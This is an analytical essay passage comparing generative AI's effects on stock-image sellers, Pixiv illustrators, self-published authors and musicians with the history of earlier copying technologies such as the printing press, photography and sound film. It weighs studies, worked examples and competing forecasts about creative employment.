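Bessen checked what had become of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census by 2010. Automation was the main reason for the disappearance of only one, elevator operators. According to Fox News, another 32 disappeared because demand fell, as with boarding-house keepers, and five because their technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Altogether, about 14 per cent of the occupations disappeared.

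The base rate of 0.4 per cent is far too low for most forecasts about creative work because it includes only occupations that disappeared completely. Telephone operators lost almost nine-tenths of their jobs from the 1950s to the 1980s, but the occupation isn't included because some jobs remained.

Broad job titles hide other losses. The 1950 census put musicians and music teachers in the same category. If there were about 135,000 American musicians around 1930, all 20,000 cinema musicians could have lost their jobs and the total would have fallen by only 15 per cent. An increase in piano teachers could have hidden even that fall. The total for artists would similarly have hidden the loss of miniature painters. Bessen checked what happened when the census renamed a category or merged it with another, but nobody can use census categories to find an occupation that never had its own.

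Bessen also separates automation from obsolescence, which makes sense because he studies machines that take over tasks within a job. A miniature painter who lost customers to photographers would probably count under falling demand or obsolescence rather than automation. A forecast of the number of miniature painters should still include such losses.

The same problem affects studies of the whole labour market. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, sorted American jobs into broad groups and measured how quickly each group's share changed. The changes took decades. Farming, for example, fell from over 40 per cent of jobs in 1880 to about 3 per cent in 1970. They found that 1990 to 2017 was the calmest period since 1880. But in those years the web destroyed much of the newspaper business, which employed too few people to affect the national figures.

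A fair base rate would have to be calculated for narrowly defined occupations, using the 80 per cent threshold. It would almost certainly fall between 0.4 per cent and the rate in the feature table, where three of the eight occupations with usable headcounts were probably eliminated.

### Why famous cases mislead

The elimination rate in the table is probably too high because people remember dramatic cases. Suppose 100 new technologies make some kind of work cheaper, and ten of them eliminate an occupation. Historians write about nine of those ten but only nine of the other ninety. Half of the cases they write about then end in elimination, although the true rate is 10 per cent.

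Stories that end well also spread easily, which biases the record in the other direction. Oks describes how the bank teller story passed from Bessen to other economists, then to bloggers and executives. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, used it in 2017 to explain why he doubted that technology would cause mass job losses. By then, according to Oks, the number of full-time tellers had fallen 29 per cent from its 2010 level.

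Vice President J. D. Vance later said that there were more tellers than when the cash machine was created, which Oks calls wrong. Vance could be narrowly right, since there were just under 300,000 tellers in 1970 and 339,200 in 2025, according to job counts from the Ford School and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But this comparison omits that the occupation doubled and then lost over 40 per cent of its jobs.

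The best protection against choosing only cases that later became famous is to start from a list made before the outcomes were known, as Bessen did with the 1950 census. The Edinburgh trade directory for 1840 could serve the same purpose for photography, because it lists every kind of business. Even these lists over-represent people who left records. Cinema musicians had a union that counted its unemployed members, but nobody counted the illuminators of early printed books, so we still can't say whether their trade grew or shrank.

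## What generative AI has done so far in the same markets

The generative AI case has not ended yet, so nobody could have picked it for a famous outcome. Software that could draw convincing illustrations appeared in 2022, and ChatGPT followed late that year. Online shops and galleries record each upload and often each sale, so economists already have fairly good evidence about pictures and books, but much less about the people who make them.

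Because generative AI makes new works, the closest earlier cases are stock photography and recorded music after 2000, when many new sellers entered and revenue per work fell.

### Stock images

In December 2022, a large stock image site announced that it would let artists sell AI images if they labelled them. It kept AI images out of some markets because of legal concerns about pictures containing brand names. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, treated each search keyword as a market and used difference-in-differences to compare the markets that AI images could enter with those they couldn't. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives newer estimates from the same project:

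| Outcome | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New images | Up 78% | Up 136% |
| Active artists | Up 88% | Up 47% |
| Active artists not using AI | Down 23% | Down 29% |
| All sales | Up 39% | Up 82% |
| Sales of non-AI images | Down | Down 28% |

Both versions show that the market grew while people working without AI did worse. The estimated sizes of these effects changed so much within a year that they are best treated as rough.

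The site charged the same prices before and after the change, so the extra sales did not come from a price cut. Buyers apparently found more pictures that suited them. Their monthly subscriptions covered a set number of images, and some buyers may have used more of their allowance, in which case revenue grew by less than sales.

The newest estimates also give a rough idea of how many sales of AI images replaced sales of other images. Suppose a market had 100 sales before the change, all of non-AI images. Afterwards it has 182 sales, 72 of non-AI images and 110 of AI images. Non-AI sales fell by 28 while AI sales rose by 110, so about one in four AI sales replaced a non-AI sale, and the rest were additional.

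Artists working without AI had 28 per cent fewer sales in total, but there were 29 per cent fewer of them, so average sales per artist hardly changed. The artists who stayed may still have lost sales. The quality of non-AI images rose by 2 per cent, which Goldberg takes as a sign that weaker artists left. If those artists had been selling very little, most of the lost sales must have come from the artists who remained. Some of those who left may have switched to AI and be earning more than before.

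In the 2025 version, artists working without AI lost more in markets for pictures without people than in markets for pictures with them. Anyone who sells a picture of a person needs that person's signed release, which is hard to get for an AI-generated face. In the smallest markets, almost all production shifted to AI.

The design's main weakness is that artists sell in several markets. An artist who gives up on pictures of sunsets might photograph branded trainers instead. Production then falls in a market with AI and rises in the comparison group, so subtracting one change from the other counts the same decision twice and exaggerates the effect. The result for sales is less vulnerable to this problem, because a buyer who needs a picture of a sunset has little use for one of trainers.

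### Illustrations on Pixiv

Pixiv is the world's largest site for sharing art in the style of Japanese animation and comics. On 3 October 2022, the company behind the writing tool NovelAI added an image generator that was unusually good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, AI images made up about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 per cent of new comics. In a comic, a character has to look the same from one panel to the next, and the software could not do that.

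In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) used this difference to compare illustrators with comic artists who had joined before the launch. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 per cent relative to those of comic artists. Fewer than one in 200 of these established artists switched mainly to AI. Newcomers posted most of the AI images. Those who worked mainly with AI uploaded about 15 illustrations a month, compared with 1.6 for the average established illustrator.

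Viewers also gave each illustration less attention after the launch. Pixiv users bookmark pictures they want to keep, and the number of new bookmarks per illustration fell by about 30 per cent relative to comics. Artists on Pixiv earn money by turning admirers into subscribers or customers, so fewer bookmarks could mean less income later, but the study has no data on income.

The evidence that AI images caused this loss of attention is fairly good. Many Pixiv users draw characters from existing series, such as Pokémon, and AI users posted far more images of some series than others. Bookmarks fell most in the series where AI images were most common. Uploads followed the same pattern, but weakly enough that it could be chance.

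The most prolific 1 per cent of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15 per cent, while the less productive half uploaded about 7 per cent more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped less experienced artists with sketches and details. They say earlier studies found falls of 21 to 38 per cent because those studies followed professional or prominent artists, who seem to have reacted more strongly than average.

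Relative to non-commercial comic artists, illustrators who advertised places to buy their work reduced uploads by about 4 per cent, while other illustrators reduced them by 9.4 per cent. The reduction for commercial illustrators is 14.3 per cent when they are compared with comic artists who also sold their work, but those comic artists' uploads had risen by about 12 per cent relative to those of non-commercial comic artists. The 14.3 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that illustrators who needed the money gave up sooner.

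The data end in March 2023, six months after the launch, so they cover only the early reaction to software much weaker than today's. Comic artists are also an imperfect comparison group. Some viewers may have moved from illustrations to comics, which would exaggerate the loss of attention. AI also affected comics a little, which would cause the loss to be underestimated.

### The number and quality of new books

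Amazon has let anyone publish an ebook at almost no cost since long before language models could write one. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) report that about 100,000 new English-language ebooks appeared there each month in 2020 and 2021, and over 300,000 a month by late 2025. They ran an AI detector, Pangram, on short previews of about 48,000 books. The share containing AI text was close to zero in 2022, rose to 30 per cent during 2023 and 45 per cent during 2024, and passed 60 per cent in 2025. Books containing AI text therefore account for roughly the whole increase.

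This surge did not show up in other counts at first, because many self-published authors never register their books. The number of books with an ISBN, the standard identifier in bookshops, fell between 2023 and 2024. But the number of self-published American titles with an ISBN rose by 38.7 per cent in 2025, to more than 3.5 million.

Reimers and Waldfogel measured how much people read each book by counting its reader ratings and adjusting for how long it had been on sale. AI books attracted about 61 per cent fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month. Much of this gap arises because authors whose earlier books had found few readers were more likely to adopt AI. Between books by the same author, the gap was less than half as large. It also narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

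Waldfogel argued that music improved after Napster because more musicians got a chance and nobody could predict which of them would succeed. The same has happened with books only to a limited extent, because AI has so far added many books that a few people like but hardly any with wide appeal. In categories where releases grew quickly, the 200 most-read new titles each month did no better than before, although lower-ranked titles did better.

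Estimates of how much readers gained in consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, have shrunk with each revision. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel thought language models could eventually raise it by a quarter to a half. A summary of later results, the NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), gives an increase of about 10 per cent for a tripling of output. The May revision puts the increase at 7 per cent for 2025, and in the newest abstract, from *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), surplus rises "only modestly". Some of the drop comes from a change in what is compared. The earlier versions compared books from before and after language models, while the May version compares all the books of 2025 with only the human-written ones.

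From 2024 on, established authors (those who had published before language models) released more books, and their output of books without AI held steady. On the stock image site, by contrast, the production of non-AI images fell by 15 per cent. The number of books doesn't show whether the authors' income also held steady.

### What self-published novels earned

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, looked at income more directly, through what readers paid. They took a random sample of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, leaving out books with almost no sales. A major publisher supplied daily sales figures. They ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, on the full text of every book rather than just a preview. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI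 text.

| Share of the text that the detector flagged | Share of titles | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25 per cent | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| More than 25 per cent | 20.0% | 11.3% |

These figures cover each book's launch, meaning advance orders and about the first 90 days on sale. On average, a book in the bottom row earned about half as much as one in the top row.

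The middle row may include books that people wrote entirely by themselves. Pangram's reported error rate is 4 in every 10,000 human-written texts, but a single flagged passage moves a novel out of the top row. If each novel has 200 passages and errors occur independently, about 8 per cent of human-written novels would have at least one passage wrongly flagged. Errors this rare would almost never put a book in the bottom row.

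Some books with a lot of AI text sold very well. The most successful one earned $643,000 in its first year, before Amazon's commission. By the second quarter of 2026, such books made up about 20 per cent of sales in the sample. Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 authors, and only 311 of them published more after they began using AI. The paper also reports that 287 of 385 authors published more, but those 385 are the ones who went on to release further AI books.

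### Whether AI books reduced other authors' revenue

The paper's most striking comparison is its least reliable. The number of books with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold over the period, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold, and Chakrabarty and colleagues treat the gap as a sign of dilution. But the sample contains only books published since January 2023, so it starts almost empty and grows, and both figures would have risen even if nothing in the market had changed.

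Suppose authors release 1,000 books every quarter. Each book earns $100 in its first quarter and $10 in every later one. This is what the sample would show:

| | First quarter | Thirteenth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Books selling | 1,000 | 13,000 |
| Revenue | $100,000 | $220,000 |
| Revenue per book | $100 | $17 |

The number of books has grown 13-fold and revenue per book has fallen by 83 per cent, although every author earns exactly what they would have earned at the start. Revenue per book has fallen because older books sell less than new ones, and the sample has no older books in its first quarter.

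Comparing launches avoids this problem, because every book gets the same time on sale. In seven of the eight genres, revenue per title for books with no AI text was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases. This is much better evidence of dilution, because the comparison leaves out AI books, so unpopular ones can't have lowered the average.

The exception was the fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror group, where revenue per title rose by 35 per cent. AI books reached these genres later and in smaller numbers, so the rise is consistent with AI having caused the fall elsewhere. However, this is only one group, and fantasy might have become more popular for reasons unrelated to AI.

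Dilution fits the years in between less well, because revenue per title rose in 2024 for books with and without AI text, even though AI books were already spreading quickly. Anyone comparing only 2023 and 2024 would have concluded that there was no dilution. The data cover only three years of launches, with none from before 2023, so it is hard to tell a lasting decline from an ordinary bad year.

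A change in who is in the group doesn't seem to explain the fall. An author who starts using AI leaves the group without AI text, so average revenue in that group would fall if the most successful authors were switching, even if nobody lost a sale. But Reimers and Waldfogel found that less successful authors were more likely to switch, which should have raised the average.

Their results are also harder to reconcile with dilution because, in their data, books without AI received about as many ratings per title in 2025 as in earlier years. They covered every category of ebook, from cookbooks to travel guides, while Chakrabarty and colleagues covered only self-published genre fiction. Readers of such fiction often move quickly from one similar book to the next, and many borrow them through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Dilution therefore seems likely in this part of the market,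 but there is little sign of it in books in general.

### AI songs that few people play

AI-generated tracks passed half of daily uploads to the French streaming service Deezer in July 2026, according to Europa Press' *La música generada con IA supera ya el 50%* (2026). RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) puts the number at 90,000 a day, so fewer than 90,000 a day were made without AI.

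*Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that AI-generated uploads have so far had little effect on what people stream. Deezer is preparing to delete tracks that nobody has played for months or that have links to fraud, which suggests that many of the uploads have no real audience.

Listeners haven't had much chance to choose these songs, though, because Deezer has kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). The low number of plays therefore shows what happens when a streaming service doesn't recommend AI music, and a service that promoted it might get a very different result.

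Many people have AI songs in their playlists without realising it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that, in a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74 per cent of streaming users did not think they had any fully AI-generated music in their playlists. It also reports Deezer's own data, which show that 57 per cent of people do. If the survey respondents are similar to the people in Deezer's data, at least 31 per cent of users are mistaken. One song is enough to count, so AI music could still be getting very few plays.

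Most services pay artists by their share of plays, so a song that nobody plays doesn't reduce what other artists earn. If AI songs made up half of the uploads but 1 per cent of the plays, other artists would lose 1 per cent of the money. Average revenue per song would fall by about half, almost entirely because of the added songs that earn little or nothing.

### Freelancers, artists and employees

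If each picture or book sells less, people may lose income but keep their jobs. Freelancers are the most likely to lose work early, because a client can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries* (Palmedo, Lutes and Safner, 2026) cites 2024 research by Hui and others, which found that freelancers in writing, design and related services had less work and lower earnings after generative AI arrived. But studies of freelancers usually follow them on a single website, so they miss clients found elsewhere.

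Palmedo and colleagues also cite work by the economist Christos Makridis, who found no fall in artists' earnings overall, but some loss of employment among those whose work is most exposed to AI. The employment result is less certain, because it varies with the data and the method. Steady average pay doesn't rule out harm to artists, because the average can hold up if those who earned least have stopped working as artists, as may have happened with accounting clerks.

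Palmedo and colleagues used official American payroll records to study employees in three industries that depend on copyright: film and recorded music, publishing, and broadcasting. From the last quarter of 2022 to the last quarter of 2024, employment in these industries fell by 6.0 per cent on average, while it rose by 3.9 per cent in all other industries. Employment in the two groups had moved in parallel before, so something seems to have changed around the time generative AI arrived.

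Palmedo and colleagues don't claim AI was the cause. Hollywood's writers were on strike for 148 days in 2023, and newspapers, which count as publishing, were losing jobs throughout the period. The publishing figures also include software companies, whose programmers face different pressures from novelists or editors. The records cover only people on a payroll, so they leave out most of the illustrators, authors and musicians in the other studies.

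The same study also compared employment with the number of job advertisements asking for AI skills in each metropolitan area. For workers with a university degree, more of these advertisements were associated with higher employment, but the link weakened after 2022. For workers aged 22 to 24, more advertisements were associated with lower employment, and that link grew stronger. These links shouldn't be read as effects of AI, because the advertisements come from the whole information sector and don't show who was hired.

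The official count of American photographers has not collapsed, but it is a poor measure of generative AI's effect on stock photography because stock pictures were only a small part of photographers' work.

### Predictions and results

Generative AI saves most of the labour of making a stock picture, an illustration, a formulaic novel or a song. The rule about labour and cross-subsidies therefore predicts that fewer people will make them without using it. Open entry should also bring in more sellers and reduce their average earnings.

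| Group | Prediction | Result so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock artists not using AI | Fewer of them | 29 per cent fewer | Right |
| All stock artists | More of them, with lower average earnings | 47 per cent more; average sales probably higher | Half right |
| Established Pixiv illustrators | Fewer of them | 10 per cent fewer uploads; nobody counted the artists | Unclear |
| Authors who published before AI | Fewer books without AI | Steady output without AI | Wrong so far |
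| Self-published genre fiction | Lower revenue per title | Lower in most genres | Probably right |
| Recording musicians | More songs, with less revenue for each | More songs; few plays for the AI ones | Half right |
| Freelance writers and designers | Less work | Less work and lower earnings | Right |

The table leaves out the payroll employees, because each industry mixes too many occupations for the rule to give a clear prediction.

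As before, these verdicts make the rule look better than it is, because the results were already known and always expecting losses would have done about as well.

The prediction has so far failed most clearly for authors, which may be partly because nobody can lay them off. The cinema musicians of 1929 stopped playing when their employers stopped paying them, but a novelist who publishes on Amazon can keep writing while earning less, and many have other jobs or write partly for pleasure. The prediction could still come true, since hand copying kept growing for years after Gutenberg before it collapsed.

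Readers also kept spending most of their money on books without AI text, much as audiences kept paying for live music in the 1920s. In the earlier cases where buyers did this, losses were small or nonexistent. But concertgoers knew the band was live, while these readers had no label showing which books contained AI text. They may have chosen human-written novels mainly because those were better, and that advantage shrinks as AI books improve.

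The rule about open entry predicts that average sales per stock artist would fall. By the newest estimates, they rose by about 24 per cent, because sales grew by 82 per cent and the number of artists by 47 per cent. By the 2025 estimates, average sales per artist fell by about 26 per cent, as the rule predicts. In both sets of estimates, the number of new images grew faster than sales. The hobbyists who joined Shutterstock could each add only a limited number of photographs, but one person with an image generator can add hundreds, so sales per image can fall while sales per person rise.

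Stock pictures, ebooks and songs were already on sale everywhere before 2022, so the rule about tiering predicts that generative AI would not shift income towards the top earners. A few AI authors have become very successful, including one whose eight books brought in $1.7 million, but on Pixiv the most prolific illustrators cut back the most. None of these studies compares how unequal creators' incomes were before and after AI, so the prediction remains untested.

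## Whether copying technologies are the right comparison for AI

A publisher who needs a picture of a lighthouse for a book cover can license a photograph, hire an illustrator or use an image generator, but the book has only one cover. Readers and listeners also have limited time. After 2000, stock photographers and musicians earned less per work because the supply of new works grew faster than spending. This effect did not depend on who made the new works.

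The best reason to compare generative AI with earlier copying technologies is that it has entered the same markets and cut the cost of supplying them, and its output competes for the same attention. The old cases should therefore be fairly good evidence about sales and revenue per work. They are weaker evidence about what happens to the people who lose work, because that depends on what AI still can't do.

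### Forecasts of growth

Some of the most optimistic claims come from Davies, Siddique and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the creative industries*, a Netflix-funded report from the London School of Economics' Growth Lab. They conclude that AI is already raising output in film, games and other creative industries, mostly by making workers more productive. They also write that technology has never been associated with large-scale pressure on jobs or wages, and that 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

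The claim about jobs is at least arguable if "large-scale" means the whole economy, though Acemoglu and Johnson would point to cotton workers in the early Industrial Revolution. It is plainly wrong for single occupations, such as America's cinema musicians and telephone operators. The 60 per cent figure shows that new occupations appear, but not that the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones.

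Davies and colleagues' best example is visual effects, where wages and employment rose as film-makers adopted more digital tools. They cite a projection that the industry's revenue will grow from $10.8 billion in 2023 to $25 billion in 2030. If studios kept spending the same share of revenue on wages, total pay would be 2.3 times as high. But if wages now take 60 per cent of revenue and AI lets studios cut that share to 25 per cent, total pay would fall slightly, from about $6.5 billion to $6.25 billion, even though revenue had more than doubled. A cut that deep is conceivable for some tasks. At K&K Design, an animation studio in Nagoya, AI cut the time needed to draw in-between frames from a week to a few hours.

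Woodbridge and O'Hare argue that AI amplifies human creativity rather than replacing it. They expect the technical side of creative work, such as drawing, lighting and editing, to become a utility, leaving taste and intent as the only things with commercial leverage. They are not forecasting more jobs, and the change they describe could reduce what creative workers earn. If a client pays an illustrator $500 for a picture, including $400 for the hours of drawing, an illustrator who keeps only the part that needs taste loses most of the fee. Woodbridge runs a studio of about fifty people that uses these tools every day, so he knows them well but also has a stake in their success.

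### The case for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products and from the slow process of changing how people work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because they first had to redesign their factories around it.

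Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that progress is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. A program can learn chess by playing against itself for a few hours, but developing self-driving cars took more than two decades because letting them learn by trial and error would have caused crashes.

Neither obstacle protects illustrators much. A bad illustration hurts nobody, and a publisher can stop commissioning covers without reorganising anything. Within three years of ChatGPT's release, most new ebooks on Amazon contained AI text. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge copywriters and translators as exceptions that have already lost many jobs. Their argument is therefore more persuasive for hospitals than for the markets that the printing press and the camera changed.

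Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, add a reason some jobs may survive even when adoption is fast. They divide knowledge work into deciding what to make, making it, and delivering something that works for the customer. AI speeds up the making, but they think better models alone will not automate the rest. An illustrator who spends weeks working out with an author what a picture book should look like does a lot of deciding. For a stock picture, the customer decides what to get and delivery is a download, so the illustrator has hardly anything left to do once AI can make the picture.

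Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on layoffs is also less reassuring for illustrators than for programmers. Since March 2025, companies reporting mass layoffs in New York have had to state whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had named AI, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. But companies report the cause themselves, and the form doesn't cover freelancers. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI reduces employment mostly through slower hiring, which layoff notices don't record.

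### What a press could not do

A language model can write a new book, which a printing press could not, so what happened to scribes is a poor guide to the future of novelists. But cameras also made new pictures, so this objection does not rule out every earlier technology as a comparison.

Every photographic portrait needed a photographer, so when demand for portraits grew, more people found work taking them. But one person with an image generator can fill thousands of orders, and customers can often make their own images. As Bessen warns, extra demand creates no work in an occupation if a machine does the whole job.

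Many artists would also dispute that what AI makes is entirely new, since developers trained the models on existing work. Woodbridge and O'Hare report that the British government's consultation on AI and copyright received 10,112 responses through its website. Of these, 88 per cent wanted AI companies to need a licence by default, and 3 per cent supported the government's own proposal, under which copyright owners would have to opt out. People who answer a copyright consultation are not a random sample. But if courts or governments agreed that AI companies need a licence, artists would have something to sell to them, as musicians had something to sell to record companies.

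A more serious objection is that AI may not leave people other work to move to. In the earlier cases, they could move to tasks the machine could not do, such as colouring photographs or typing. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people turned to mental work when machines took over physical work in the Industrial Revolution, and that it is not obvious what they would turn to if machines took over mental work as well.

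Narayanan and Kapoor reply that whatever people automate becomes cheap, so human effort shifts to tasks that haven't been automated, including some that don't exist yet. They expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking the results. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI could not learn those tasks too, since companies can pay people to record themselves at work, then train a model on the recordings. Theahura thinks the dispute depends on whether AI keeps gaining abilities until it can do everything people can. If it does, the blogger considers it almost a tautology that no jobs will be left.

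Some buyers want a person to do the work. Audiences kept paying for live bands in the 1920s even though radio was free. But this preference helps illustrators only if customers care who drew the picture, and buyers of stock images have rarely shown that they do.

The slow start of AI's economic effects does not settle whether copying technologies are the right comparison. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. The historical cases partly support this. Scribes' and bank tellers' jobs seemed safe for years after the printing press and the cash machine arrived, so slow early effects are poor evidence that jobs will remain safe. But both machines were normal technologies, so a sudden fall in employment later on would not prove that AI is something else.

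### Book prices and the price of a benchmark score

AI is getting cheaper far faster than any earlier copying technology did. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research by Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

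By contrast, book prices fell by 2.4 per cent a year after Gutenberg, according to Dittmar and Seabold in LSE Business Review. At that rate, a 13-fold fall takes about 106 years. Books of unchanged content and format are a fairer comparison, because Roodman and Bye also hold quality constant. Those prices fell by 1.7 per cent a year, so a 13-fold fall would take about 150 years.

However, the two series measure different things. The price of a book is what a reader pays for a finished product. According to Conversable Economist's *What Did Gutenberg's Printing Press Actually Change?* (2019), the price of 200 pages fell from weeks of wages to much less than a day's. The cost of a benchmark score is what it costs to run a model on a test question, and running a model is only one part of producing a book cover or a novel.

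Suppose a publisher used to pay an illustrator $300 for a cover. It now spends $1 on computing and $49 on an hour of a designer's time to choose and correct an image. If computing becomes 13 times cheaper, the cover costs $49.08 instead of $50, a fall of less than 2 per cent. The big saving came when the publisher stopped hiring the illustrator. The next big saving will come if a better model makes the designer's hour unnecessary, and a series that holds performance constant can't show when that will happen.

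Customers also move on to better performance each year. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, yet the cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose. Buyers were getting better answers for similar money. Some of the price drop may also be temporary. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, points out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so customers may be paying less than the service costs to provide.

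The decline also slows over time. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. The slower rate is still far faster than any fall in cost in the history of books.

How quickly customers switch matters to workers, and AI has closer precedents for that than the price figures suggest. Cinemas cut about half their musicians in two years, and cities that got dial telephones cut young operators even faster, so a fast collapse would not be new. AI may differ more in how many occupations it affects at once, because a cinema organist in 1930 could at least look for office work, which sound film did not affect.

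### If AI could do all office work by 2028

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a forecast that, if correct, would leave the historical cases of little use within a few years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to build AI researchers that it would choose over the best human team in the world working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to automate all white-collar work. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

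Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, they infer that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. They then extrapolate in several ways, and most of the results have the AI researchers arriving between early 2027 and mid-2028.

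The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them start from the same METR estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of progress this fast by November was below 4 per cent even in the most aggressive version of the group's own model. The group now keeps only the simulated futures that match the new estimate, so it is relying on unusual runs of a model that has just been wrong. But the model underestimated progress, so its error is hardly a reason to expect slower progress.

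If the forecast is right, an illustrator could not avoid the problem by switching to work as an art director, an editor or an accountant, since AI could do those jobs too. In all the historical cases, people could move to other work, even if it was worse.

But companies may not automate a job as soon as they can. AT&T, for example, took decades to replace its operators after it had the equipment. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), published on the same day as the forecast, restated the view that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) had argued in July that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan also accepted that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that keeps improving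 itself.

Both sides could be right about the economy as a whole, because AI could match the best experts in 2027 and most employers could still take years to use it. Freelance creative workers would probably be among the first affected, because their clients can switch to AI with the next commission.

### Three other reference classes

Choosing a class is a matter of deciding which features of AI count, and people who reject the copying technologies still need something to put in their place. Three alternatives are mechanised factory work, the offshoring of skilled services and the replacement of horses by engines. They lead to quite different expectations for an illustrator:

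| Reference class | What happens to the illustrator | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying technologies | Earns less per picture; moves to work the software can't do | People who leave illustration find other skilled work |
| Mechanised factory work | Supervises software alongside people who can't draw | Untrained workers get the jobs, and skilled workers lose their pay advantage |
| Offshoring | Loses commissions that a client can fully describe in writing | Losses follow how easy the brief is to write, however hard the picture is to draw |
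| Horses | Can't earn a living from illustration or anything else | Leavers do worse in every occupation, and worse each year |

Mechanisation fits best if AI makes drawing skill unnecessary but still needs an operator. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay describes modern factory work as largely monitoring and programming machines, with people doing the jobs that still need dexterity or judgment. The number of operators would then depend on demand, as it did in the cotton mills Bessen studied. On Pixiv, uploads became more equal between prolific and less productive illustrators, as we would expect under mechanisation, though there is no data on their pay.

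Offshoring puts different tasks at risk. A company can send work abroad if it can explain what it wants and receive the result online, so a difficult technical drawing with an exact specification may go abroad before a simple sketch that a client and an artist work out together. Narayanan and Kapoor note that anyone who has outsourced software knows how much effort goes into specifying it. If AI made the drawings, that effort would stay with the illustrator or pass to the client. The comparison fails on supply, because foreign illustrators are limited in number and can charge more as demand grows, whereas AI companies can add computers, and the cost of a given level of AI performance keeps falling.

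A researcher could test whether mechanisation or offshoring is the better comparison by sorting freelance commissions by how much drawing skill they need and how many rounds of discussion they usually take. If mechanisation is the better comparison, pay should fall most where drawing skill used to earn a premium. If offshoring is the better one, commissions that take little discussion should disappear first, including the difficult ones.

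The horse is the bleakest comparison. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million around 1960, a decline large enough that an occupation would count as eliminated. Tractors and lorries had taken over nearly all the work horses could do, and horses whose work no longer covered the cost of their feed could not be trained for anything else.

An illustrator's cost of living is the equivalent of a horse's feed. Suppose she needs $2,000 a month and can draw twenty pictures in that time, so she has to charge $100 each. If AI and someone to check its work can supply a picture for $40, matching that price would cut her monthly income to $800. She would be better off in any other job that pays $2,000, and as long as such jobs exist, her situation is like that of the telephone operators. It would be like the horse's only if AI had also pushed pay in other jobs below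 $2,000.

Unlike horses, people can vote, own shares in the companies that replace them, and buy things from each other because a person made them. These differences might keep people fed even if they lose their jobs.

Healthy employment today doesn't rule out the horse comparison. The number of American horses grew through most of the nineteenth century while railways spread, because goods still had to get to and from the station. A better test would follow illustrators from one year to the next, as Feigenbaum and Gross followed telephone operators. Losses about as large as the older operators' would suggest that the earlier cases still apply. If each year's leavers did worse than the previous year's, whatever work they tried next, the horse would start to look like the better comparison.

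## How to turn the cases into a forecast

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, proposed a procedure for turning past cases into probabilities. Experts list past cases that resemble the new one, rate how similar each is, and match each outcome to a possible outcome of the new case. An administrator then works out the forecast from their answers, so the experts are less able to bias it towards what they already believed.

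### Tests of the method

Green and Armstrong asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Experts using their unaided judgement were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. When experts used structured analogies, 46 per cent of their forecasts were right. The figure was 60 per cent among experts who could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one. But those experts may have known more about conflicts, so the procedure may not explain all of the improvement.

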